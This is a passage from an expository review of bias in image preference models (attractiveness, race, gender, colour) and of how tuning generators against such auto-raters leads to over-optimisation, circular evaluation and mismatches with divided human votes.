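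The bias also changed what generators produced. The team gave generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted their starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model, trained on human ratings of photographs, estimated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. Average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. PixArt-α's average HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, though it should have fallen as the faces stopped matching the prompt, which HPSv2.1 also receives.

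Fine-tuning two other generators, one with HPSv2.1 and one with PickScore, also made faces more attractive, as well as younger and more often female. Some of the measured increase in attractiveness may reflect better image quality, because fine-tuning also removed visible flaws and the model that estimated attractiveness could have given cleaner images higher scores.

To reduce the bias, Mannering and colleagues adjust each score *S* according to the estimated attractiveness *A* of the face:

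$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

Suppose two faces score 11 and 10 and have attractiveness values of 0.8 and 0.3. With *β*<sub>0</sub> at −2 and *β*<sub>1</sub> at 0, both adjusted scores are 9.4. The method chooses the two constants by minimising:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when the two are independent, and *λ* sets its weight. The team fitted the constants on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested them on 9,000 more. Across four preference models, the correlations between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the adjustment and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

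This test didn't establish whether the adjusted scores were better at judging quality. If attractive faces also tend to have fewer flaws, the adjustment removes deserved credit, just as a correction for length can penalise useful detail. The adjustment also depends on a model of attractiveness that has its annotators' biases. Asking voters about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference would reduce the bias toward attractive faces at its source, but didn't eliminate it in this study.

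### Race, gender and sexualised content

Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of matched pictures in which the people differed mainly in race or gender. For each scoring model, dataset and prompt, they fitted a regression:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \text{error}$$

Many of the coefficients for race and gender weren't close to zero, especially when the prompt named an occupation. They would have been if the scores depended only on quality and the pictures were equally good. Pictures of women tended to score higher for jobs held mostly by women in the United States, and pictures of men for jobs held mostly by men. The only exceptions were some jobs held mostly by women for which pictures of men scored higher. The differences were smaller in pictures that included a uniform or a workplace.

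HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore ranked pictures of White people highest for favourable descriptions and much lower for unfavourable ones. VQAScore and CLIP were not trained on preference votes, so votes can't be the only source of these patterns. The pictures and captions used in a model's earlier training are another likely source.

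The pictures weren't perfectly matched, since earrings, facial hair and backgrounds sometimes differed. Average ranks also show how consistent a difference is, but not how large. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a different result for race using pictures of people doing everyday things such as baking. They converted each model's scores into shares for seven ethnic groups, so equal treatment would give each group about 14%. HPSv2.0 gave White people about 10%. A preference model's racial bias may therefore depend on the kind of picture and prompt.

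To find out how these scores affect generated pictures, Abdel Magid and colleagues used the same method of adjusting the starting noise. An image generator turns random noise into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Each step changes the noise *ε* slightly:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta \nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\left[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p)\right]$$

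Here *G* is the generator, *p* is the prompt and *R* is the scoring model. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the noise would most increase the quantity in brackets, and *η* sets the step size. *K* keeps the noise similar to what the generator normally receives. A positive *λ* raises the score and a negative one lowers it. The generator's weights don't change.

Generators rarely produce varied people for a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", so the team first searched for noise that would make the prompt produce, for example, a Black female doctor. They then took 100 optimization steps to raise the picture's score. According to the team's classifier, optimizing for HPS changed 89.2% of the pictures of non-White people into pictures of White people, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures of White people nearly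 always stayed that way. Optimizing for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of women into men, and optimizing for CLIP changed more than 26%.

When the team lowered the scores instead of raising them, far more of the non-White people stayed non-White. The direction of the change in score therefore mattered, which would not be the case if the specially chosen noise were so fragile that any change returned the generator to its usual White doctor.

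A second experiment used prompts that specified gender and an ordinary activity, such as a person eating a pizza or holding a book. Raising the PickScore led a classifier to flag a larger share of pictures as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work, with an increase of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. No other scoring model had as strong an effect overall, though ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor produced a similar gender gap with one of the generators. PickScore's training data may be responsible, since an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in it.

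All these figures depend on classifiers. The team assigned race and gender by comparing each picture's CLIP vector with the average vectors of photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. This measures only how closely a picture resembles those photographs, and a picture of a doctor in a hospital differs from a plain portrait in many ways besides race and gender. CLIP was also one of the models used to steer the pictures, and HPS and PickScore are based on it. Steering could therefore change a picture's label without changing the person as much as the new label suggests. Human ratings of the pictures before and after steering would show how often this happened.

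The classifier for sexual content has a different weakness, because people disagree about what is unsuitable and the classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's. However, the gender gap is nearly as large when measured by the number of pixels of exposed skin, which doesn't depend on what counts as unsuitable. The classifier's standards therefore probably don't explain most of the difference.

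The direction of gender bias can change between versions of the same preference model. Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scored men higher than women by 0.60 standard deviations, while HPSv2.1 scored women higher by 0.10. PickScore and CLIP also scored women higher, by 0.12 and 0.07. The HPSv2.1 result fits Mannering and colleagues' finding that the model changed 61 faces from male to female and only three from female to male.

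Cai and colleagues also looked for the bias in the votes. When voters for HPSv2.0's dataset chose between a picture of a man and one of a woman, they favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. PickScore's voters favoured women for 11 of 18, which could easily be chance. A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that preference models learn gender bias from their labels. The team trained two models, both starting from CLIP, on millions of pairs showing a man and a woman doing the same activity. They labelled the man as preferred for one model and the woman for the other. The model trained to prefer men favoured them by 1.53 standard deviations, and the model trained to prefer women favoured them by 0.74.

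One video generator showed men about 90% of the time before tuning. Tuning it with a preference model that favoured men raised the share to 98%, and tuning it with one that favoured women lowered it to 65%. HPSv2.0 raised the share to 96%, while PickScore lowered it to 69% and HPSv2.1 to 61%. A biased preference model can therefore make a generator's output more balanced if the generator is biased the other way.

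### Brightness, composition and colour

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each prompt, a generator produced 16 versions, and a scoring model selected the best and the worst. They then trained the generator to produce versions like the best more often and versions like the worst less often. They did this with nine scoring models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and had GPT-4 rate the results for brightness, composition and colour.

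| Generator | Scoring model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

HPSv2 led to brighter, more vivid pictures with more complex compositions than PickScore did. The difference was large for BrushNet but very small for FLUX.1 Fill. A second rater, Qwen3-VL, ranked the scoring models in the same order but with smaller gaps. For BrushNet, the difference in colour was 3 points instead of nearly 11.

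Yuan and colleagues conclude that PickScore favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours, but their analysis of the training data suggests that it may just lack HPSv2's strong biases on these features. GPT-4 rated the winning and losing pictures in 1,000 pairs from each model's dataset. In HPSv2's data, the winners scored 1.4 points higher for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, all three differences were below 0.25 points, so its voters seem to have been almost indifferent to these features. HPSv2's voters may not have cared much about colour either, if the better generators in their dataset also made more colourful pictures.

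The same bias helped one generator more than the other. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, and training with HPSv2 made them unnaturally bright and busy. Their overall rating from GPT-4 rose only from 79.4 to 79.9 out of 100, compared with 82.7 after training with PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and its rating rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and to 84.2 with PickScore. *HPSv3* (2025) claims that tuning with its newer preference model gives more natural colours than tuning with older ones.

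The ensemble in the table ranks the 16 versions with each scoring model and averages the ranks. Suppose HPSv2 ranks a vivid version first and a muted one fifth, while PickScore does the reverse. Both versions have an average rank of 3, so a version that both models rank second would win. On the same benchmark, the ensemble's overall ratings were 82.2 for BrushNet and 84.6 for FLUX.1 Fill, just below the best single model for both. A developer who uses the ensemble doesn't need to know in advance which preference model suits the generator.

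As with panels of text judges, averaging can't cancel a bias that the models share. Yuan and colleagues found that a later version of their ensemble amplified such biases, so they gave more weight to two models that hadn't learned from preference votes. An ensemble of PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 would probably still favour attractive faces, since each of the four does.

### When the voters share the bias

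HPSv2 and PickScore had quite different effects on BrushNet's colours, but they agreed with people almost equally often. On 500 pairs of inpainted pictures, HPSv2 matched volunteers' choices 82% of the time and PickScore 80%. A developer could not predict from these percentages alone that one of the models would make BrushNet's pictures garish.

A bias can raise a preference model's agreement with human raters. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of equally good portraits and choose the portrait with the more attractive face in 70 of them. A model that always picks the more attractive face would agree with them on 70 pairs, while one that ignores attractiveness would agree on about 50. Removing the bias would therefore lower the model's measured accuracy.

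One could argue that a preference model is supposed to predict exactly these votes. People who say they prefer a picture with an attractive face or bright colours haven't made a mistake, and a developer who wants to know which picture users will choose needs a model that accounts for those preferences. A developer who decides which reasons for a vote are legitimate also replaces the voters' judgement with their own. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to tuning generators towards a single average taste, but accept that such an average exists statistically and that models which follow it aren't malfunctioning.

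This reply is convincing if the model is only used to predict votes, but less so if a developer treats its score as a measure of quality. The participants who ranked photographs by fidelity still favoured attractive faces, so their rankings partly reflected attractiveness. A leaderboard based on such votes could reward a generator for drawing better-looking people even if its image quality had not improved.

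The reply also doesn't justify ignoring a user's explicit request, even if the general preference is real. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the prompt asked for a noisy, badly lit picture. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a picture that followed the prompt and 11.56 to a polished one that didn't. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a case where the prompt asked for a black-and-white picture and HPSv3 scored a colour one higher. These are individual examples, but the "unattractive face" experiment found the same problem with HPSv2.1 across thousands of pictures.

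A vote between two pictures also records only a preference between those two, not a view about what all pictures should look like. If 60% of voters prefer the more attractive face when two pictures are equally good, a preference model can reproduce that 60% correctly. But a generator tuned to maximize the model's score will produce the attractive face nearly every time, and the other 40% of votes will have almost no effect. Likewise, someone who chooses a picture of a White doctor over another picture hasn't voted for nearly every doctor to be White. A developer can therefore accept every vote as a sincere preference and still reject the output of a generator tuned to those votes.

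Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt explicitly requests it, which would be consistent with both the prompt and the voters' judgements of quality. The rule is easy to apply to "a photo of an unattractive face". A prompt for a film star on a red carpet doesn't mention attractiveness, but many users would expect it, so a developer would still have to decide how literally to read the prompt.

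## What happens when a generator is adapted to an auto-rater

A developer can adapt a generator to an auto-rater by choosing among the generator's outputs, rewording its prompts or retraining it. Each method makes high-scoring outputs more common, and an output can score high because it is good or because the auto-rater overrates it. Over-optimisation is adaptation that raises the score while quality as people judge it stalls or falls. Many researchers call this "reward hacking", although it doesn't require an intention to cheat.

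### From ratings to changes

The simplest method is best-of-N. The generator makes N outputs for a prompt, the auto-rater scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, as Kirstain and colleagues did with 100 pictures per prompt. The generator doesn't change, so the developer can switch to another auto-rater at any time. But N outputs have to be generated and rated for every request.

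Rewriting the prompt can take less computation in the long run. A language model proposes several wordings of a request, the generator makes pictures from each, and the developer reuses the wording with the highest average score. The language model can also examine the failures and revise the wording over several rounds. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) used a search like this to improve the instructions for a judge. When the search is for a generator's prompt, the winning wording may add things that the auto-rater scores highly but the user never asked for, such as dramatic lighting.

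Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the generator's weights. The training data are pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with a person's or an auto-rater's choice of winner. For each pair, the loss is:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

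Here *σ* is the logistic function, *y*<sub>w</sub> is the winner and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the loser. The generator now gives an output with probability *π*, and before training it gave the same output with probability *π*<sub>ref</sub>. This is the loss used to train preference models, except that an output's score is *β* times the logarithm of *π*/*π*<sub>ref</sub>. DPO therefore needs no separate preference model during training.

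At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the winner 1.5 times as probable as before and the loser half as probable, the bracket becomes 1.10, and with *β* at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.640. Most image generators start from noise and remove it step by step, which makes the probability of a finished picture hard to calculate. A version of DPO for these generators adds noise to both pictures and measures how accurately the generator predicts that noise. The loss falls when training improves the generator's accuracy more on the winner than on the loser.

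In DPO, the pairs usually stay the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes new outputs at every step, the auto-rater scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had their generator make 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts at every step. They compared each picture's score with the average for its prompt and converted the difference into a weight between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is neutral. A picture one standard deviation above the average gets 0.6, and one standard deviation below gets 0.4. Because the auto-rater keeps scoring new outputs, training can find and reinforce mistakes that no fixed set of pairs would have contained.

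### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Suppose the true quality of a generator's pictures follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an auto-rater's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error with the same distribution. This auto-rater would pick the better of two random pictures 75% of the time, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% on generated pictures in Multimodal RewardBench 2.

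If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 pictures, its score will be 2.50 on average but its true quality only 1.25. The remaining 1.25 is error. Errors average zero over all the pictures, but a picture with a large positive error is more likely to win. In general, the expected quality of a picture with score *s* is:

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

Here *σ*<sub>q</sub> and *σ*<sub>e</sub> are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the errors were twice as large, only a fifth of the winner's score would be quality.

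Selection still helps in this example. The winner is 1.25 better than an average picture, and choosing from 100 pictures would raise that to 1.77. Errors of this kind exaggerate the gain but don't reverse it. Quality falls only if the highest scores go disproportionately to bad pictures.

Suppose another auto-rater scores 99% of pictures exactly right. The other 1% have garish colours, which give them a true quality of −2 but a score of 4. The table shows the average result of keeping the highest-scoring picture.

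| Pictures to choose from | Score of the winner | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.45 | −0.35 |

With 100 pictures, there is a 63% chance that at least one is garish, and a garish picture nearly always wins. This auto-rater would pick the better of two random pictures about 98% of the time, yet using it to choose from 100 pictures is worse than choosing at random. The first auto-rater was right only 75% of the time and still improved the result. Agreement on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't show whether an auto-rater is safe to adapt to, because the errors that matter may be rare in those outputs. Retraining can go further than best-of-N by making garish pictures the generator's usual output.

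### Over-optimisation in text

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because having people judge the outputs at every stage of adaptation would have been expensive, they used a large "gold" preference model instead. They trained smaller preference models on the gold model's choices, adapted a language model to the smaller ones, and scored its outputs with the gold model. As adaptation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

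The team measured the amount of adaptation as a distance, *d*. This is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different outputs have moved from their original values. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant *α* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *β* sets how fast errors reduce the gain. Their values differ between the two methods and between preference models. With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, best-of-N would reach its highest quality at a distance of 2 and return to its starting quality at a distance of 4. The divergence for best-of-N is at most about log N − (N − 1)/N, so those distances correspond to choosing from about 150 outputs and about 24 million. A developer is unlikely to generate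 millions of outputs for each prompt, but reinforcement learning can move a generator a long way without doing so.

Larger preference models, and those with more training data, allowed more adaptation before quality suffered. Ban and colleagues found a similar benefit from more data in image generation. They trained a preference model on different numbers of human votes and adapted the same image generator to each version. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the adapted generator's pictures over the original's 53.7% of the time with about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set of more than 5 million. Models judged the results in both studies, so neither directly measures how much people would have liked the outputs.

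### Artefacts in pictures

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adapt Janus-Pro, an open image generator from DeepSeek, to four scores. The first came from HPS, a preference model. The second came from Grounding DINO, a detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, and the third from ORM, a multimodal model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS and Grounding DINO. The team tracked these and several other scores over about 3,000 training steps.

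Each generator improved mostly on the kind of score it was trained on. Training with HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score but lowered the prompt-matching scores, and all the measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM raised the prompt-matching scores but lowered the aesthetic ones. PickScore and VQAScore, which no generator was trained on, showed no consistent improvement.

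The pictures changed in ways that fit these scores. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated colours, while the two matching scores led to plain scenes with centred objects. All four generators also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the scores penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues used 202 pairs in which only one picture had artefacts. With ties counted as half, HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, Grounding DINO in 58% and ORM in 56%. Grounding DINO tied on 143 of the pairs, as expected of a detector that recognises a bent racket as a racket.

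Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is an extra score from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general multimodal model. They ask it whether a picture contains unintentional artefacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. They refined the question's wording with about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the pairs, though this figure may be too high if any of those pictures were also used to refine the question.

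GPT-4o then judged how realistic the generators' pictures were on the WISE benchmark. The table shows its scores, from 0 to 1, for two sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Scores used in training | Small | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | | 0.547 | |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
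| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised GPT-4o's realism score in every case. It lowered the aesthetic score of both HPS-trained generators, probably because their colours became less vivid. GPT-4o hadn't supplied any of the scores used in training, so the rise in its realism score is better evidence of improvement than a rise in ArtifactReward itself. But GPT-4o's realism criterion is close to what ArtifactReward measures, and no people compared the final pictures.

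The same table only partly supports the claim that training with the original scores does harm. Training with them raised the small generator's realism in all four cases, and lowered the large one's only when HPS or Grounding DINO was used alone. A small generator may make so many bad pictures that even a flawed score improves it. Hong and colleagues' charts also show that the original scores did not reduce artefacts during training, but not that the scores caused them. The evidence that artefacts became worse is mainly the example pictures they selected.

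### One generator, six raters

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with feedback from a different auto-rater. People then ranked the six versions' pictures for 100 prompts on each of three aspects: matching the prompt, safety and freedom from demographic bias.

The team had also measured how often each auto-rater chose the right picture from a pair. The table compares these percentages, which leave out ties, with the average rank that people gave the generator adapted to that auto-rater, where lower is better.

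| Auto-rater | Correct on matching | Generator's rank on matching | Correct on safety | Generator's rank on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 70.1 | 2.35 | 41.3 | 2.39 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 2.50 | 100.0 | 1.89 |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0 | 2.54 | 95.1 | 1.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9 | 2.62 | 78.9 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4V | 67.0 | 2.68 | 97.6 | 1.94 |
| InternVL | 67.6 | 3.05 | 60.0 | 2.35 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o gave the best feedback overall. The generator adapted to its feedback has the best average over the three aspects, slightly ahead of the one adapted to Gemini Ultra's. But people ranked the generator adapted to HPSv2.1, a much smaller model, highest on matching.

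An auto-rater's accuracy was a useful guide to its generator's rank on safety but much less so on matching, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.31. These correlations are rough because there were only six auto-raters. InternVL was more accurate than GPT-4o on matching but produced the worst generator. Counting ties as errors makes the correlation for matching slightly negative, mainly because HPSv2.1 gave many pairs nearly equal scores.

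The training method also mattered. In a smaller comparison, people ranked generators that the team had adapted with either DPO or DDPO, a form of reinforcement learning. With GPT-4o's feedback, the average ranks were similar, at 2.20 for DPO and 2.28 for DDPO. With Claude 3 Opus's feedback, DDPO did worse, with an average rank of 5.17 compared with 3.00 for DPO. An auto-rater with poor judgement may do more harm in reinforcement learning than in DPO, though one case can't establish that.

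People ranked the six adapted versions, so none could come first just by exploiting its own auto-rater. But the ranking didn't include the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the experiment shows which feedback worked best but not whether any of it improved the generator.

### Circular evaluation

Many studies measure improvement with the same auto-rater they used for training. *AGFSync* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline with no human labels. The language model GPT-3.5 writes the prompts, and an image generator makes eight pictures for each. Gemini Pro turns each prompt into questions whose correct answer is "yes", and BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, checks the pictures against them. An aesthetic model and CLIP also score each picture. The total is a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights of 0.35 for the questions, 0.55 for CLIP and 0.10 for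 aesthetics. Each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring pictures become a pair for DPO.

CLIP has the largest of these weights, but a score's influence on the total also depends on how much it varies. All three scores use a scale from 0 to 100. If a prompt has ten questions, one different answer changes the total by 3.5 points. CLIP's score would have to change by 6.4 points to have the same effect, and CLIP scores usually lie close together. Training on the combined score raised the average CLIP score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 27.0 to 27.3.

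After training, the question score of SDXL, a newer generator, rose from 82.0 to 83.3 and its aesthetic score from 60.9 to 65.2. The same models were used to select the training pairs and to measure these gains, so the gains show that DPO raised the scores it was optimising, but not that anyone would like the new pictures more. An and colleagues also used GPT-4V as a separate judge, and it picked the adapted generators' pictures over the originals 62% to 68% of the time.

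They then checked GPT-4V against 58 graduate students, who agreed with its general preference 78% of the time. But the students saw only nine pairs, all chosen from those where GPT-4V had preferred the adapted generator, so their answers can't show whether people prefer that generator overall. Suppose GPT-4V prefers the adapted generator on 62 of 100 pairs and people agree on 78% of those 62. That gives the adapted generator about 48 wins. If people also agree with GPT-4V on 78% of the other 38 pairs, the adapted generator wins about 8 of those, for a total of about 57. If they agree on all 38, it wins none of those and loses overall.

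Two different auto-raters can share some of the same errors. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 pictures, the first auto-rater measured a gain of 2.50 when the real gain was 1.25. A second auto-rater with equally large but unrelated errors would correctly measure 1.25 on average. If the two auto-raters' errors instead had a correlation of 0.56, the figure that Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models' errors on text, the second would measure a gain of 1.95. Two preference models trained on similar votes might share even more of their errors.

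A generator can supply its own feedback. In *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Janus-Pro writes prompts, makes pictures, answers questions about them and trains on the resulting pairs. The team first examined pairs from an earlier method that took the best and worst of several pictures for the same prompt. In many pairs, both pictures satisfied exactly the same parts of the prompt, so labeling one as better taught the generator nothing useful about matching the prompt.

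Oh and colleagues instead generate the losing picture in each pair from an altered prompt. If the original asks for a green dress, the altered prompt might ask for a red one. The generator then checks both pictures, discards doubtful pairs and keeps the pair with the best winner. Training on these pairs raised the larger Janus-Pro's score for colours, shapes and textures on T2I-CompBench++, an automatic benchmark, from 0.418 to 0.756. Without the checking step, the score still reached 0.716. The altered prompts had already made it fairly clear which picture should win, so most of the gain didn't depend on the generator's judgement of its own pictures.

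Other models scored the benchmarks, so the evaluation wasn't fully circular, but Oh and colleagues had modelled their training prompts on T2I-CompBench++. On GenEval, which has different prompts, the score rose only from 0.796 to 0.831. GenEval's errors leave strong generators little room to improve, so this smaller gain doesn't disprove the larger one. Human comparisons of pictures from before and after training would be better evidence than either benchmark.

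### Preferences, rubrics and a veto

Ban and colleagues at Arena made the most thorough recent attempt to limit over-optimisation. They adapted FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, using either PickScore or a new preference model trained on Arena's votes. With either preference model alone, the score kept rising during training, but quality as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash soon stopped improving and then declined. The adapted generators increasingly left out things specified in the prompts.

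The remedy adds two checklist scores to the preference score. One is the share of the prompt's requirements that a picture meets, according to a model that answers about 18 questions per prompt. The other penalises unrequested additions, but only when the prompt leaves little freedom, as in a request for a logo with no background. The team standardises the scores to put them on a common scale, then adds them with equal weights. For the prompt about three red cups, an attractive picture with four cups might get 1.2 for preference and −0.9 for meeting the requirements, for a total of 0.3. A duller picture with three cups might get −0.2 and 0.9, for a higher total of 0.7.

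The team then examined 205 pictures on which the adapted generator had failed and found two recurring faults. One was garbled writing that the prompt hadn't asked for, and the other was a photographic look where the prompt had specified another style. They had a model detect these faults during training, but instead of subtracting a penalty they used a veto:

$$\bar{z} = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

Here *z* is the preference score on the common scale, and *v* is 1 if the model detects a fault that matters for the prompt and 0 otherwise. A picture with garbled writing drops to 0 if its preference score is 1.5, but stays at −0.5 if its score is −0.5. A picture without faults earns nothing extra, so the generator can't raise its score just by satisfying the detector. When the team instead gave a bonus to pictures without faults, the adapted generator beat the original 52.6% of the time, compared with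 63.5% with the veto.

The table shows how often two judges preferred the adapted generator's pictures to the original's on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. "Arena" and "PickScore" are the preference models used in training.

| Training scores | Arena, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Arena, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
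| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Preference and requirements | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| The same, with unrequested additions penalised | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| The same, with the veto | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

Adding the requirements score made the clearest difference. A generator trained on that score alone won only about 37% of comparisons under either judge, so the preference score was also necessary. Using fault detection as a veto worked better than using it as a bonus, but no better than leaving it out. The veto may still have been useful, because the generators trained with and without it failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights gave the best results.

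Gemini's percentages are probably a little too high. For each row, the team used these prompts to test the generator at five stages of training and reported the stage that scored highest with Gemini, so the figures benefit from the same selection effect as best-of-N. The team did not use GPT-5.4 to choose the stage. In the last row, the better preference model is the Arena model according to Gemini but PickScore according to GPT-5.4.

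Human votes on Arena's public leaderboard provide a stronger test. The final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202, 69 points more than the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The lead is much larger than the two scores' margins of error, 13 and 14 points. The team also adapted Ideogram-4, a stronger open generator. Its score rose from 1204 to 1223.5, the highest of any open model on the leaderboard in early September 2026. That gain corresponds to winning only about 53% of comparisons, and the new version's score had a margin of error of 13 points.

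These results are less circular than AGFSync's, because the people who voted on the images had no part in the training scores. A generator that only exploited errors in the Arena preference model would have done badly in their votes. But the preference model learned from earlier visitors to the same site, and the training prompts also came from Arena users. The test therefore shows that the generators became better at winning votes on Arena. If Arena voters share a preference for attractive faces, the generators may have learned to satisfy it. People who use image generators for other purposes might prefer the original more often.

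The live vote also covered only generators trained with the combined scores, not a version of Ideogram-4 trained without the checklists. That version, trained on the Arena preference score plus a score for rendering text correctly, won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original when Gemini judged them. The evidence that the checklists prevented over-optimisation therefore still comes from auto-raters.

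## Disagreement between people and individual taste

Scoring auto-raters by how often they agree with people favours one that always gives the majority's answer over one that reflects how divided people are. Suppose 100 people compare two pictures of a lighthouse and 60 choose picture A. A benchmark that uses majority votes as labels would mark an auto-rater correct if it always answered "A", even though it would give the same answer if all 100 people had chosen A. An auto-rater that answered "A" on 60% of runs and "B" on 40% would reflect the split accurately, but it would match a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for the one that always answers "A".

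This can reverse a ranking over many pairs, for example when people narrowly prefer generator X on 70 of 100 prompts and strongly prefer generator Y on the other 30.

| Prompts | Number | People who choose X | Majority verdicts for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow preference for X | 70 | 60% | 100% |
| Strong preference for Y | 30 | 10% | 0% |
| All | 100 | 45% | 70% |

An auto-rater that matched the majority on every pair would give X a win rate of 70%, which is the share of prompts on which X is the more popular choice. But people choose X only 45% of the time, so Y would rank first on a leaderboard like Arena's, which counts individual votes.

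### Matching the distribution of votes

An auto-rater could instead estimate the share of people who would prefer each output. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, to do this for pairs of chatbot answers. Each model reads answers A and B and writes the probability that a person would prefer B.

The team tried two kinds of training with the same number of votes. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, so if six votes favoured B, the model learned to write 0.6. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. A single vote can't show a 60/40 split, but the reward makes an accurate estimate the best strategy over many pairs:

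$$\text{reward} = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model writes, and *y* is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 if the voter chose A. If 60% of people prefer B, always writing 1 earns an average reward of 0.60, writing 0.5 earns 0.75, and writing 0.6 earns 0.76, the highest possible average. A reply with no readable probability earns nothing. The team also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, but it worked less well in the main tests.

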